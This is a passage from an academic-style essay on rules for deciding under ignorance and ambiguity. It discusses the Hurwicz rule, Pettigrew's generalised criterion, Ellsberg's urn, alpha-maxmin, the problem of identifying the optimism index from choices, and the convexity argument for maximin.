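That doesn't remove the arbitrariness. Gustafsson suggests counting two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. He counts two outcomes as different unless rationality requires indifference between them. The test covers all possible options, not just the available ones, because otherwise adding an option could change the list of states and so reverse the ranking of the existing options. He admits that this would probably increase the number of states enormously.

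Schwarz objects to this suggestion with the example of someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black. She can bet that the next raven will be black or that it will not. There are many more ways for a raven not to be black than to be black, and possible options could distinguish all of them. If she applied a Laplace rule to a list that detailed, she would bet against black.

Giving equal probability to each distinct outcome of an option, instead of to each state, does not avoid the problem either. As Gustafsson points out, J and L each have just two distinct outcomes, 1 and 2, so they would tie again.

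### Which condition to give up

The economist Ken Binmore takes the opposite side in *Rational Decisions* (2008). According to Gustafsson, Binmore considers column duplication an indispensable axiom for decisions under ignorance, along with row adjunction, symmetry, a complete and transitive ranking, and strict rather than strong dominance. He argues that a person who knows nothing about the states has no reason to treat two duplicates as separate, equally probable possibilities. The Hurwicz rule satisfies all of Binmore's axioms, so his position is consistent.

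Norton (2008) gives a similar account of ignorance in *Ignorance and Indifference*. He argues that someone in complete ignorance has the same degree of belief in an outcome as in each of its parts, so a probability distribution cannot represent her beliefs. If she knows nothing about the weather, she is no more confident of rain than of light rain. Probabilities cannot work like this, since the probability of rain is the sum of the probabilities of light and heavy rain.

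So Gustafsson's theorem is not enough by itself to answer the old objection to the Laplace rule. A defender of the Hurwicz rule can still say that its recommendations do not depend on how anyone divides the states, but must also accept that an option can be better in one state, and worse in none, without being better overall.

Ignorance does not seem to justify such a tie. Pettigrew mentions that expected utility theory permits ties of this kind when the only state in which two options differ has probability zero. But a person without evidence has no grounds for assigning any state probability zero. The argument for choosing D over C also requires no opinion about how likely state 2 is or how to divide it. If D is better than C throughout state 2, it is better in every part of it.

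Schwarz notes that other writers have contested several of the five conditions, including strong dominance for risk-averse people. One reason to doubt row adjunction is that a polite guest may decline the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. Schwarz answers that the theorem also covers a person who cares only about her immediate pleasure. Neither manners nor risk aversion gives her a reason to violate any condition, and she still cannot satisfy all five.

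Others have accepted that ties are not transitive. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, argue that rational rules for complete ignorance must have this feature. They argue that the best and worst outcomes approximately determine the ranking, and that other effects add only a second-order correction. Cohen and Jaffray (1983), in *Approximations of rational criteria under complete ignorance and the independence axiom*, again found that rational rules depend almost entirely on the two extremes.

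Congar and Maniquet, in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, require strict preferences, but not ties, to be transitive. They combine column duplication and strong dominance with Savage's independence axiom and independence of the scale of utility. Under Savage's axiom, states where two options have the same payoff do not affect how the options rank. Exactly three rules satisfy all these conditions: the protective criterion, a "hazardous" rule that mirrors it, and a neutral rule that combines the two.

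These results show that a person can keep both column duplication and strong dominance. The swaps from Y to Z to X show what she gives up by doing so. The ban on dominated options is a solution of the same kind, and F still loses to E under it.

### One weight for each rank

Pettigrew sides with Gustafsson and gives up column duplication. This allows him to give the intermediate outcomes some weight. Suppose there are n states, and list an option's utilities from best to worst as u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ uₙ. His generalised Hurwicz criterion gives the option the score

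λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where the weights λ₁ to λₙ are not negative and add up to 1. The best outcome gets λ₁, the second-best gets λ₂, and the worst gets λₙ. In expected utility theory a weight belongs to a state, whereas here it belongs to a position in the order. One and the same state can therefore get a high weight for one option and a low weight for another.

The original rule is the special case in which λ₁ is α, λₙ is 1 − α and all other weights are 0. Equal weights give the Laplace rule.

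Any positive weight on the middle outcome, λ₂, ranks D above C, and a weight above about 0.00001 ranks F above E. In less extreme choices, such as the earlier one between R (100, 25, 0) and S (60, 50, 30), a larger weight is needed to change the ranking. Under the original rule with an index of one half, R scores 50 and S scores 45. If the middle outcome gets a weight of λ₂ and the extremes share the rest equally, S ranks above R once λ₂ exceeds 1/6.

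Pettigrew derives the criterion from axioms close to Milnor's. He keeps a transitive ranking, symmetry, strict dominance and linearity, together with a form of continuity. In place of column duplication he uses an axiom about adding options together, state by state:

if a ∼ a′ and b ∼ b′, then a + b ∼ a′ + b′,

provided that all four options order the states alike. This means that no state is better than another under one of the four options and worse under another.

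With three states, two comparisons determine the weights. Let λ₁ be the guaranteed utility that ties with (1, 0, 0), and let λ₁ + λ₂ be the guaranteed utility that ties with (1, 1, 0). Then λ₃ is 1 − λ₁ − λ₂. Any other option is a sum of pieces like these. R, for example, is (75, 0, 0) plus (25, 25, 0). By linearity, these pieces tie with guaranteed utilities of 75λ₁ and 25(λ₁ + λ₂), respectively. Both pieces rank the states in the same order, so by the addition axiom R ties with a guaranteed 100λ₁ + 25λ₂, which is its generalised score.

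The proviso about order is essential. Pettigrew's earlier blog post, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, stated the addition axiom without it. But by symmetry (1, 0) ∼ (0, 1), and (0, 1) of course ties with itself. Adding the two ties together gives

(1, 1) ∼ (0, 2).

The generalised scores of these options are 1 and 2λ₁, so λ₁ must be one half. With more states, similar sums make all the weights equal, which leaves only the Laplace rule. The book's proviso blocks this argument because (1, 0) and (0, 1) order the states differently. The proviso is also reasonable, since the two risky options together guarantee a utility of 1, which a cautious person may prefer to a gamble between 0 and 2.

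Strong dominance no longer causes a contradiction. It only requires every weight to be positive, because an outcome with zero weight could improve without raising the score.

Giving up column duplication also allows criteria other than this one. Maskin considers the requirement that adding a state in which all options do equally well should not affect the choice. Together with strong dominance and several of Milnor's conditions, this requirement yields the Laplace rule. If utilities only rank outcomes, similar conditions yield leximin or its optimistic counterpart. Leximin chooses D over C, but it also chooses E over F because E's worst outcome is 0.01 higher.

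### What the extra weights cost

The original rule requires its user to justify one number. With ten states, the generalised criterion requires nine, and the axioms do not determine how the weights for a table with ten states relate to those for a table with two. Someone who could not defend an index of 0.3 against one of 0.4 will find these weights even harder to defend.

The ranking can also depend on how the states are divided. In Gustafsson's two-state table, (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie whatever the weights. Splitting the second state in two turns them into (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which score 1 + λ₁ and 1 + λ₁ + λ₂, so the second option is better if λ₂ is positive. Pettigrew accepts this. He thinks a risk-sensitive person can reasonably treat a choice with a best, a second-best and a worst case differently from one with only a best and a worst.

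Another of Pettigrew's examples raises a problem for that reply. His six-year-old godson knows only that Joe, Donald and Jo are running for president. The boy could list three possibilities, one for each candidate winning, or two, that Joe wins and that Joe loses. Pettigrew uses this to question whether rationality requires the boy to assign equal probabilities to the items on one list rather than the other. The same question arises for weights that depend on how many items the list contains.

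In *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, a critical review of the book, Schwarz observes that, of the conditions Pettigrew considers, the criterion satisfies the same ones as a rule that starts from equal probabilities and then adjusts them for a person's attitude to risk. Lara Buchak developed this kind of adjustment, which uses a function r to turn the probability p of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a weight r(p). With n equally probable states, λ₁ is r(1/n), λ₁ + λ₂ is r(2/n), and so on. If r(p) = p², the weights are 1/4 and 3/4 for two states, and 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 for three.

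One function now determines the weights for tables of every size, which the generalised criterion lacked. This also connects the treatment of intermediate outcomes to the way the states are divided. The Hurwicz rule corresponds to a function r that equals α at every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Because r is flat there, splitting a state changes nothing and the intermediate outcomes get no weight. If r rises anywhere in that range, some intermediate outcomes count, but the evaluation also depends on the number of states.

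Schwarz also complains that the weights ignore how good or bad the outcomes are. Suppose utility equals money, and one option pays $10,000 or $900,000 while another loses $10,000 or pays $1 million. A person who hates losing money takes the first. But when one option pays $10,000 or $12,000 and another pays $8,000 or $20,000, she takes the second, which is riskier, because she cannot lose money on either. With two outcomes the generalised criterion is the Hurwicz rule, and no single index fits both choices, since the first requires an index below 1/6 and the second requires one above 1/5. A defender could answer that the utilities should include her special dislike of losses, in which case they would not equal the dollar amounts.

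The rule can also lead someone to make a series of choices that leaves her worse off in every state than another series would have. Pettigrew gives an example with three options, (0, 8), (8, 0) and (3, 3), where each pair lists the payoffs in two possible states. Anyone with an index below 3/8 prefers (3, 3) to either of the others. If she chooses first between (3, 3) and (0, 8), and then between (3, 3) and (8, 0), she takes (3, 3) both times and gets 6 in total. Taking the risky option both times would have given her 8 in either state. Pettigrew proves that some series of choices leads to a loss of this sort unless all the weights are equal.

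Pettigrew solves this by using the criterion only once, for a person's first degrees of belief. After that she has probabilities and should maximise expected utility. So he does not offer the criterion as a general method for practical decisions.

### Whether complete ignorance ever occurs

Bayesians hold that rational people reason with probabilities, so they think the search for weights starts from a mistake. Schwarz, who doubts that anyone ever lacks probabilities, imagines finding a discarded plastic bag in a park. A companion who knows no more about the bag offers you a bet in which you pay a penny if it contains a red tetrahedron with the letters "R.H.S." on it in green ink, and otherwise receive a million pounds. Under maximin, you would refuse the bet because you could lose a penny.

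The Hurwicz rule accepts the bet at any index above about one in a hundred million, if money measures utility. Suppose instead that you lose £1 million if the tetrahedron is in the bag and gain £1,000 if it is not. The rule then rejects the bet at any index below 0.999. Most people would be almost certain that the tetrahedron is not there, but the rule has no way to use that near-certainty.

Schwarz has a closely related objection to symmetry, the axiom that someone without evidence should not care which state a payoff falls in. Pettigrew finds the axiom compelling, but to Schwarz it "looks insane", because even a person with no evidence should not treat all states alike. Suppose a castaway sees 17 birds on an island, all of them green. She should expect the next one to be green too. But she can learn this from the 17 birds only if she already gave more weight to worlds in which such patterns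 continue than to worlds in which they suddenly stop. If she had given all possible sequences of colours equal weight, she would have learned nothing about the next bird.

Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, argues that two of the axioms behind expected utility imply that a person with no information about the states must act as though they were equally probable. He accepts that complete ignorance can occur, but argues that it gives her no reason to abandon expected utility.

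The best answer to the Bayesian is that people nearly always have some opinion about the odds, but not one precise enough to settle the choice. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cites Leonard Savage, who invented Bayesian decision theory, in support. Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a "small world", in which a person can examine in advance the consequences of everything she might learn and revise her snap judgements until they are consistent. In a large world, such as scientific discovery or macroeconomics, she cannot even list what she might learn.

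Binmore adds that Savage's axioms require only consistency. A person who satisfies them acts as though she had exact probabilities, but the axioms don't ensure that those probabilities are accurate or give anyone else a reason to share them. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) distinguish two kinds of rationality in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. Someone who picks an exact probability on little evidence may be subjectively rational, but she will struggle to convince others that her choice is right.

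Even vague probabilities can be enough to settle a choice. Suppose a person choosing between E and F can say only that state 2 has a probability of at least one in a thousand. F's expected utility is then at least 0.98 points higher than E's on every distribution she considers possible, so she can choose F without an optimism index. Similarly, she can accept the variant of the bet on the plastic bag if she is sure that the chance of a tetrahedron is below one in a million.

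In harder cases, one option will have the higher expected utility under some of the probability distributions she considers possible and the lower under others. An index could then be useful again, as a weight on the highest expected utility instead of the highest single payoff. But Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem does not support that use, because the theorem applies only where nothing distinguishes one state from another.

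## The rule applied to sets of probabilities

Someone who cannot settle on one probability can usually still rule some out. Hansson's range for the chance of rain, from 5 to 99 per cent, allows many probability distributions, which decision theorists collectively call a set of priors.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg wrote that people can be in this position when their evidence is scanty, unreliable, or plentiful but conflicting. He called such situations ambiguous. An American who knows nothing about cricket can comfortably bet on which side will bat first if a coin toss decides it, but may well hesitate to bet heavily on which side will win the match. Ellsberg expected research and development and the performance of a new president to seem ambiguous too.

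### From payoffs to expected utilities

Alpha-maxmin is the Hurwicz rule applied to expected utilities instead of single payoffs. Let P be the set of priors, and let E(a, p) be the expected utility of option a under the distribution p. The score of a is

α · (highest E(a, p) for any p in P) + (1 − α) · (lowest E(a, p) for any p in P).

If P contains every possible distribution, one of them gives the option's best state a probability of 1 and another does the same for its worst state. The highest and lowest expected utilities are then the best and worst payoffs, and the formula becomes the plain Hurwicz rule. If P contains a single distribution, the highest and lowest expected utilities are equal, and the rule is to maximise expected utility. If the index is 0, only the lowest expected utility counts, which is the rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for in 1989.

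The formula for the threshold index still holds, with expected utilities in place of payoffs. Taking the umbrella still guarantees 15. With a chance of rain between 10 and 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility between 12.6 and 16.2. The lowest value is 2.4 below 15 and the highest is 1.2 above it, so the threshold is 2.4/3.6, or two thirds, compared with five sixths under complete ignorance. If the forecast narrows to between 5 and 15 per cent, the lowest expected utility of leaving the umbrella is 15.3, so even a complete pessimist leaves it at home.

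How much a catastrophe counts now depends on how probable the evidence allows it to be. The earlier option R, changed so that it yields −1,000 in state 3, had a threshold of 0.96 against S. Suppose the evidence caps the probability of state 3 at 1 per cent and doesn't otherwise restrict the probabilities. R's expected utility then ranges from 14.75 to 100 and S's from 49.8 to 60, so the threshold falls to 0.47. The cap now mostly determines the catastrophe's influence, as the index did under complete ignorance, and the person who sets the cap has to defend it.

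Using a set of priors also lets intermediate outcomes affect the ranking. Options C and D, which differ only in state 2, tie under the plain rule although D is almost 1,000 points better in that state. If every distribution in the set gives state 2 a probability of at least 1 per cent, D's lowest and highest expected values are both about 10 points above C's, so D ranks higher at every index. The tie returns if the set includes distributions that give state 2 zero probability.

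### Ellsberg's urn

In Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 yellow or black ones, the chance of drawing red is exactly one third, and the chance of yellow could be anything from 0 to two thirds. Give a win utility 1 and a loss utility 0:

| Bet | Red | Yellow | Black | Chance of winning | Alpha-maxmin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 | 2α/3 |
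| Red or black | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 + 2α/3 |
| Yellow or black | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred red to yellow, and yellow-or-black to red-or-black. No probabilities can explain both choices, because if red is more probable than yellow, red-or-black is more probable than yellow-or-black. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, his axiom about states with equal payoffs. The two pairs of bets differ only in the black column, which pays 0 on both of the first two bets and 1 on both of the others. Ellsberg notes that Savage's principle corresponds closely to Milnor's column linearity.

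The plain Hurwicz rule does not explain the choices either, because each bet has a best payoff of 1 and a worst of 0, so all four score α. Alpha-maxmin explains them exactly when α is below one half, because red then scores higher than yellow (1/3 > 2α/3) and yellow-or-black scores higher than red-or-black (2/3 > 1/3 + 2α/3). Above one half both preferences reverse, a pattern Ellsberg found in a minority of people. At one half the scores are the same as if each colour had a probability of one third.

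The scores also suggest why someone might violate column linearity on purpose. Adding a payout on black gives the bet on yellow, whose chance of winning was unknown, a known chance of two thirds, but it makes the previously known chance of winning the bet on red unknown.

These preferences are called ambiguity aversion, and in some people they persisted after reflection. Ellsberg reports that Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's axioms, while Jacob Marschak cheerfully violated them. Savage himself wanted to violate them when Ellsberg last tested him. These reports did not come from a controlled experiment and do not establish that the choices are rational, but they make it hard to attribute the choices to carelessness.

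### A best estimate and the confidence in it

Alpha-maxmin treats all the distributions in the set alike, although a person may find some of them much more credible than others. In his 1961 article Ellsberg therefore gave a separate role to her best estimate, the single distribution she would choose if she had to name one. Let ρ be her confidence in it, from 0 to 1. The score of an option is

ρ · (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) · (lowest expected utility in the set).

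He took the idea of combining the two from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. In the urn, someone might estimate one third for each colour and have a confidence of one quarter. With a utility of 6 for winning, as in Ellsberg's own table, the bet on red scores 2 and the bet on yellow 0.5, while red-or-black scores 2.5 and yellow-or-black 4. She therefore prefers red to yellow and yellow-or-black to red-or-black, as people commonly do. If a few draws from the urn raise her confidence to three quarters, yellow rises to 1.5 and red-or-black to 3.5. Her preferences stay the same, but the gap within each pair shrinks, and at full confidence the two bets in each pair score equally.

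Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage objecting that the rule counts the bad possibilities twice, since the decision maker's best estimate already includes everything she knows about them. The decision maker answers that she would rely on her estimate if the stakes were pennies, but she knows how little evidence supports it. When the stakes are high, she also wants to know how much she could reasonably expect to lose. The objection is strong if her estimate contains all her information, but she replies that two people can have the same estimate based on very different evidence, and the estimate alone does not record the difference.

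The article mentions only in passing that some people might prefer to stress the hopeful possibilities. In his dissertation, Ellsberg made room for both. His "restricted Hurwicz criterion" is alpha-maxmin over the distributions that a person considers reasonable. His "restricted Bayes/Hurwicz criterion" adds the best estimate:

ρ · (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) · (alpha-maxmin score).

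At α = 0 this is the rule of 1961, and at ρ = 0 it is alpha-maxmin. It is always equivalent to alpha-maxmin over a smaller set, formed by moving every distribution in the original set a fraction ρ of the way towards the best estimate. Each option's highest and lowest expected utilities then move the same fraction of the way towards its expected utility under the best estimate. In the urn, a confidence of one quarter narrows the chance of yellow from between 0 and 2/3 to between 1/12 and 7/12. Greater confidence therefore narrows the range, and the index still determines where in the range the score falls.

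If the original set contains every distribution, the same formula gives ρ times an ordinary expected utility plus 1 − ρ times the plain Hurwicz score. Alain Chateauneuf, Jürgen Eichberger and Simon Grant gave axioms for this version in 2007. It suits someone who assigns a probability to every event but distrusts all these probabilities about equally.

When the index is low, all these rules favour options whose prospects are well understood. Ellsberg observed that this often means keeping the existing policy. Its risks may be large, but people think they know them, whereas a new policy raises questions that nobody has data on. He added that this confidence may be self-deception, "based on ignoring some treacherous possibilities". A low index does not protect against this mistake, because a possibility hardly affects the score if every distribution in the set gives it a low probability.

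### Why choices may not reveal the index

Alpha-maxmin uses a set of probabilities to describe what a person's evidence leaves open, and an index to describe her attitude to not knowing more. Her choices can fit many different combinations of set and index, so they may not separate the two.

Take bets on and against a single event, each with utility 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the event's probability lies between l and h, the scores are

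bet on the event: l + α(h − l)

bet against it: (1 − h) + α(h − l).

Suppose we observe that someone values the first bet at 0.2 and the second at 0.6. These combinations all fit:

| Index α | Range of probabilities | Bet on | Bet against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

She is a complete pessimist with fairly good information in the first row, and is much less pessimistic but knows much less in the last. The two scores add up to 1 − (1 − 2α)(h − l), which here is 0.8, so (1 − 2α)(h − l) must be 0.2. If the index is higher, the range must be wider to give the same product. The difference between the scores puts the middle of the range at 0.3, and since no probability can be negative, the range can be at most 0.6 wide. Her index therefore lies between 0 and 1/3, and bets on this event cannot narrow it further.

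The index is below one half if the sum is below 1, and above one half if the sum is above 1. At one half, the sum is always 1 and the width of the range has no effect. Someone with that index and a range from 0.1 to 0.5 bets exactly like someone who is certain that the probability is 0.3.

More complicated bets do not remove the problem. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, worked out which combinations fit the same choices over all possible options. (They put α on the worst case, as most of this literature does, so the values here are 1 minus theirs.) If α and a smaller index β both fit, and both are below one half, then the set that goes with α consists of all distributions of the form

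γp + (1 − γ)q, where γ = (1 − α − β)/(1 − 2α)

and p and q belong to the set that goes with β. For indices of 0.25 and 0, γ is 1.5. The range from 0.2 to 0.4 then stretches to a highest value of 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 and a lowest of 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, as in the table.

Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, showed that the indices that fit a person's choices always form a closed interval. In his example, there are three states, the index is 1/4, and the set contains all distributions within a distance of 1/8 of (3/8, 1/4, 3/8). An index of 0 with a distance of 1/16 fits the same choices, as does an index of 3/8 with a distance of 1/4. The index cannot exceed 3/8 because the set at that index already contains a distribution that gives the second state a probability of zero.

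An index estimated from choices therefore depends on what the researcher assumes about the set, even in the laboratory. The researcher also cannot simply apply that index to another decision. Someone who infers an index of 0.25 from the bets above and applies it to a range supplied by a panel of experts is assuming that the bettor's own range was 0.1 to 0.5. If it was 0.2 to 0.4, her index is 0.

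### Attempts to separate attitude from belief

In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (2002, in print 2004), Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci tried to recover the set from choices alone by looking for hedging. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a bet on red to a bet on black. Her preference reverses if each bet is replaced by a coin toss between that bet and a bet on yellow, because the bet on yellow hedges the bet on black but not the bet on red. The mixture of black and yellow wins with a chance of exactly 1/3, while the mixture of red and yellow wins with a chance somewhere between 1/6 and 1/2.

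Her preference for red over black thus depends on what she does not know about the urn. Ghirardato and colleagues call a preference unambiguous if no mixture of this kind can reverse it. They prove that, under fairly weak axioms, there is exactly one set of distributions such that she unambiguously prefers one option to another whenever the first has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in the set. All her choices then follow the alpha-maxmin formula over that set, but the index can differ between options. To make the index constant, they add an axiom that she is indifferent between two options if their expected utilities span the same range.

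That last axiom restricts the index far more than it appears to. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) proved in *The α-MEU model* that when the number of states is finite, an alpha-maxmin preference satisfies all the axioms only if the index is 0 or 1. If the states form a continuum, such as all the numbers between 0 and 1, the axioms can allow other values of the index.

With two states, the bets at 0.2 and 0.6 lead the method to a range from 0.2 to 0.4 whichever row of the table is true, because her choices only ever reflect those two probabilities for the event. She always acts on the worst case in that range, so the method wrongly classes her as a complete pessimist even if her index is 0.25 and her range is from 0.1 to 0.5.

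The method also assumes that ambiguity is the only reason people violate the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with a third in the same proportion should not change their ranking. Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge that people violate it even when they know the probabilities. The method also treats someone who sees large gaps in her evidence, but always acts on a single probability estimate, as if she saw no gaps.

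#### Assuming more about the set

In 2015, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took another approach, which was to restrict the set in advance. As Hartmann describes their model, a person has ordinary probabilities for some events and is completely ignorant about the rest, apart from the limits that those probabilities imply. Her set contains every distribution consistent with the probabilities she has. In the urn, she has probabilities for red and for not-red, so her set is the one in Ellsberg's example, with the chance of yellow anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

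With the set fixed, one bet is enough to find the index. If she values the bet on yellow at 1/6, then 2α/3 = 1/6 and α is 1/4. But this result depends on the assumed set. For someone who feels sure that the urn contains at least ten balls of each colour, the probability of yellow ranges from 1/9 to 5/9, and the same valuation gives an index of 1/8.

Peter Klibanoff and colleagues restrict the set differently, for situations that repeat indefinitely, such as draws from an urn with each ball put back. Under every distribution they allow, the draws are independent and have the same probabilities. Their approach doesn't cover one-off decisions, for which people most want an index.

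#### Asking for more than choices

Frick and colleagues keep the set of probabilities general and use more information about the person. Following Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, they distinguish objectively from subjectively rational choices. The objective ranking contains only the comparisons that the person finds uncontroversial, so it may leave many pairs of options unranked. The subjective ranking covers every pair, because it records what she would choose if she had to.

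If the bettor is sure only that guaranteed amounts below 0.1 are worse than the bet on the event and amounts above 0.5 are better, her range is 0.1 to 0.5. If she switches at 0.2 when forced to choose within that range, her index is 0.25, because 0.2 is a quarter of the way up. If she is instead unsure only between 0.2 and 0.4 and still switches at 0.2, her index is 0. Under the axioms of Frick and colleagues, the two rankings together determine the set uniquely, and they also determine the index unless the set contains just one distribution.

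Their main axiom plays the same role as the Arrow-Hurwicz theorem did under complete ignorance. One option is "more secure" than another if it is clearly at least as good as every guarantee that the other clearly matches. It has "more potential" if every guarantee that is clearly at least as good as it is also clearly at least as good as the other option. If an option is more secure and has more potential, the decision maker must rank it at least as high when forced to choose. In effect, the ranking may depend only on each option's highest and lowest expected utilities. A further axiom says that mixing each of two options with the same guarantee must not change their ranking. This keeps the index constant, much as linearity did for Milnor.

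Alpha-maxmin therefore has its own theorem, which does not require complete ignorance, but it keeps the Hurwicz rule's weakness. If the set contains every distribution, D is uncontroversially better than C, since it does at least as well on all of them and better on most, yet a person forced to choose between them is still indifferent. Under the main axiom, what happens between the two ends of the range can be ignored, and someone who rejected that assumption for payoffs has little reason to accept it for expected utilities.

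Frick and colleagues discuss one suggestion for observing the uncontroversial ranking in practice, which is to charge people a small fee for the right to change their minds later. Those who decline to pay are presumably sure of their choice. This gives some evidence, though a person may also decline because she is stubborn or doesn't care about the stakes.

Hill (2019), in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, adds options that can include lotteries for which the person is told only a set of probabilities. If we tell her that a lottery wins with a chance between 0.1 and 0.5, we don't have to guess the range, and the value she puts on the lottery reveals her index. The same index then applies to events for which she has to form her own range. This assumes that people feel the same about vagueness in what they are told as about vagueness in their own opinions.

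#### Fixing the index first

*Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences* (Hartmann, 2023) gave the first axioms for alpha-maxmin that use only ordinary choices and allow any set of probabilities. It reverses the problem by starting from a given index and stating the axioms a person must satisfy for that index to fit.

The axioms concern pairs of options that hedge each other perfectly, like the bets on and against an event. If one option is better than another in every state, its complement is worse than the other's complement in every state. Moving from the second option to the first is therefore a gain, and moving from the second's complement to the first's is a loss. The axioms limit how much the gain and the loss may differ in size. The limit depends on the index, and when the index is near one half, the two must be almost equal.

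With the index given, choices determine the set of probabilities uniquely, so it is possible to test whether an index of 0.25 is compatible with someone's choices. The test cannot show that 0.25 is the correct description, because other indices in the interval are also compatible with those choices. The result does not cover an index of exactly one half, where Hartmann's axioms fail. His counterexample is a rule that ranks options by the second-best of three outcomes. The rule satisfies the axioms, but no set of probabilities turns it into alpha-maxmin with that index.

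#### Doing without a single index

Other papers let the index vary between options. In *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity* (2019), Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq model a person's belief as the outcome of a game between two forces, Pessimism and Optimism, which allows her to be cautious about some options and hopeful about others. In *Obvious representations* (2025), Hartmann and Baccelli start from obvious dominance, the principle that an option ranks at least as high as another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best. This places the value of every option between its worst and best outcomes, so it can be written as a Hurwicz score with some index. But one cannot infer a person's general attitude from these indices unless further conditions relate them across options.

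*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) removes the index. One option is better than another only if it scores higher on both an optimistic and a pessimistic evaluation, each of which uses a set of distributions. This settles whether to take the umbrella when the chance of rain is between 5 and 15 per cent. When the chance is between 10 and 30 per cent, neither option is better, which reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help someone who has to decide.

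### Learning and changing one's mind

The usual way to handle new evidence is to update every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and then apply alpha-maxmin. Frick and colleagues show that this makes the identification problem worse. In their example with three states, one person has an index of 1/4 and gives state 1 a probability between 1/6 and 5/6. The other has an index of 0 and a range from 1/3 to 2/3. Both treat the other two states as equally probable, and they initially agree on every choice. After both learn that state 3 has not occurred, the ranges become 2/7 to 10/11 and 1/2 to 4/5. The first person now values a bet on state 1 at about 0.44 and the second values it at 0.5, a difference that their earlier choices could not have revealed.

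Updating can also make a person abandon her plans. Suppose someone with an index of 0.25 holds the bet on yellow-or-black, which she prefers to red-or-black, and then learns that the ball is not black. The chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of yellow between 0 and 2/3, so red scores 1/2 and yellow 1/6, and she wants to switch. Yet the news rules out only a case in which her choice made no difference, since both bets win if the ball is black. If she foresees the switch, she knows that hearing the news will in effect leave her with red-or-black. Before the news, that bet scores 1/2 and her present one 2/3, so she would give up to a sixth of the prize's value to avoid hearing it.

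Ghirardato and colleagues show that unambiguous preferences do not reverse in this way, and that they stay consistent over time if and only if the person updates every distribution in her set. For the remaining choices, one remedy is to require the set to be "rectangular", meaning that it contains every combination of the probabilities it allows for the news and the probabilities it allows after the news. This restores consistency at an index of 0, but Frick and colleagues cite work by Patrick Beissner and others showing that it is not enough at other values. Requiring a rectangular set can also contradict the evidence. In the urn, a rectangular set for this piece of news would allow the chance of red to be anything from 1/9 to 1, although the person knows that it is 1/3.

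The index may also change. Frick and colleagues' axioms for updating determine the new set of probabilities but not the new index, so a surprise, for example, could make someone more cautious. For the version that combines one distrusted estimate with the plain Hurwicz score, they report that one standard updating rule keeps the index constant, another always lowers it and a third always raises it.

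## The case for an index of zero

Neither the Hurwicz rule nor alpha-maxmin sets a value for the index. Of the two main arguments for setting it at zero, one starts from the value of hedging and the other from the idea that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain justifies risking them.

### Hedging and the convexity axiom

Suppose one option yields 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while another yields 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Whichever option a person picks, she may get nothing. But if she lets a fair coin decide, she has an even chance of getting 1 in either state, so her expected utility is ½. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, use this example, following Luce and Raiffa, to show how randomising can hedge against uncertainty.

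The convexity axiom requires that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either of them:

if a ∼ b, then ½a + ½b ≽ a.

Here ½a + ½b is the option whose utility in each state is the average of a's and b's. In the two-state example, the Hurwicz rule satisfies the axiom at any index up to one half, because each option scores α and their mixture scores ½.

With three states, the rule violates the convexity axiom at every index above zero. The options (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each have a best outcome of 1 and a worst of 0, so both score α. Their even mixture, (½, ½, 0), scores α/2. The axiom requires the mixture to score at least α, so α must be 0. Milnor therefore obtained maximin by adding convexity to the axioms for the Hurwicz rule.

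But the third state also removes the original reason for hedging. The coin raised the lowest expected utility from 0 to ½ when there were two states, but with three the mixture still yields 0 in state 3, so it doesn't protect against the worst case. The Hurwicz rule ignores the mixture's only advantage, which is that it yields something in two states instead of one.

One can therefore satisfy convexity by counting intermediate outcomes instead of setting the index to zero. For example, Pettigrew's generalised criterion with weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 on the best, middle and worst outcomes gives (1, 0, 0) a score of 1/9 and the mixture a score of 2/9. Any weights that never decrease from the best outcome to the worst satisfy convexity, because an option's score is then the lowest average that any assignment of the weights to the states can produce, and mixing two equally good options cannot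 reduce that minimum. So a person can value hedging and still give the best outcome some weight, provided she gives up column duplication.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

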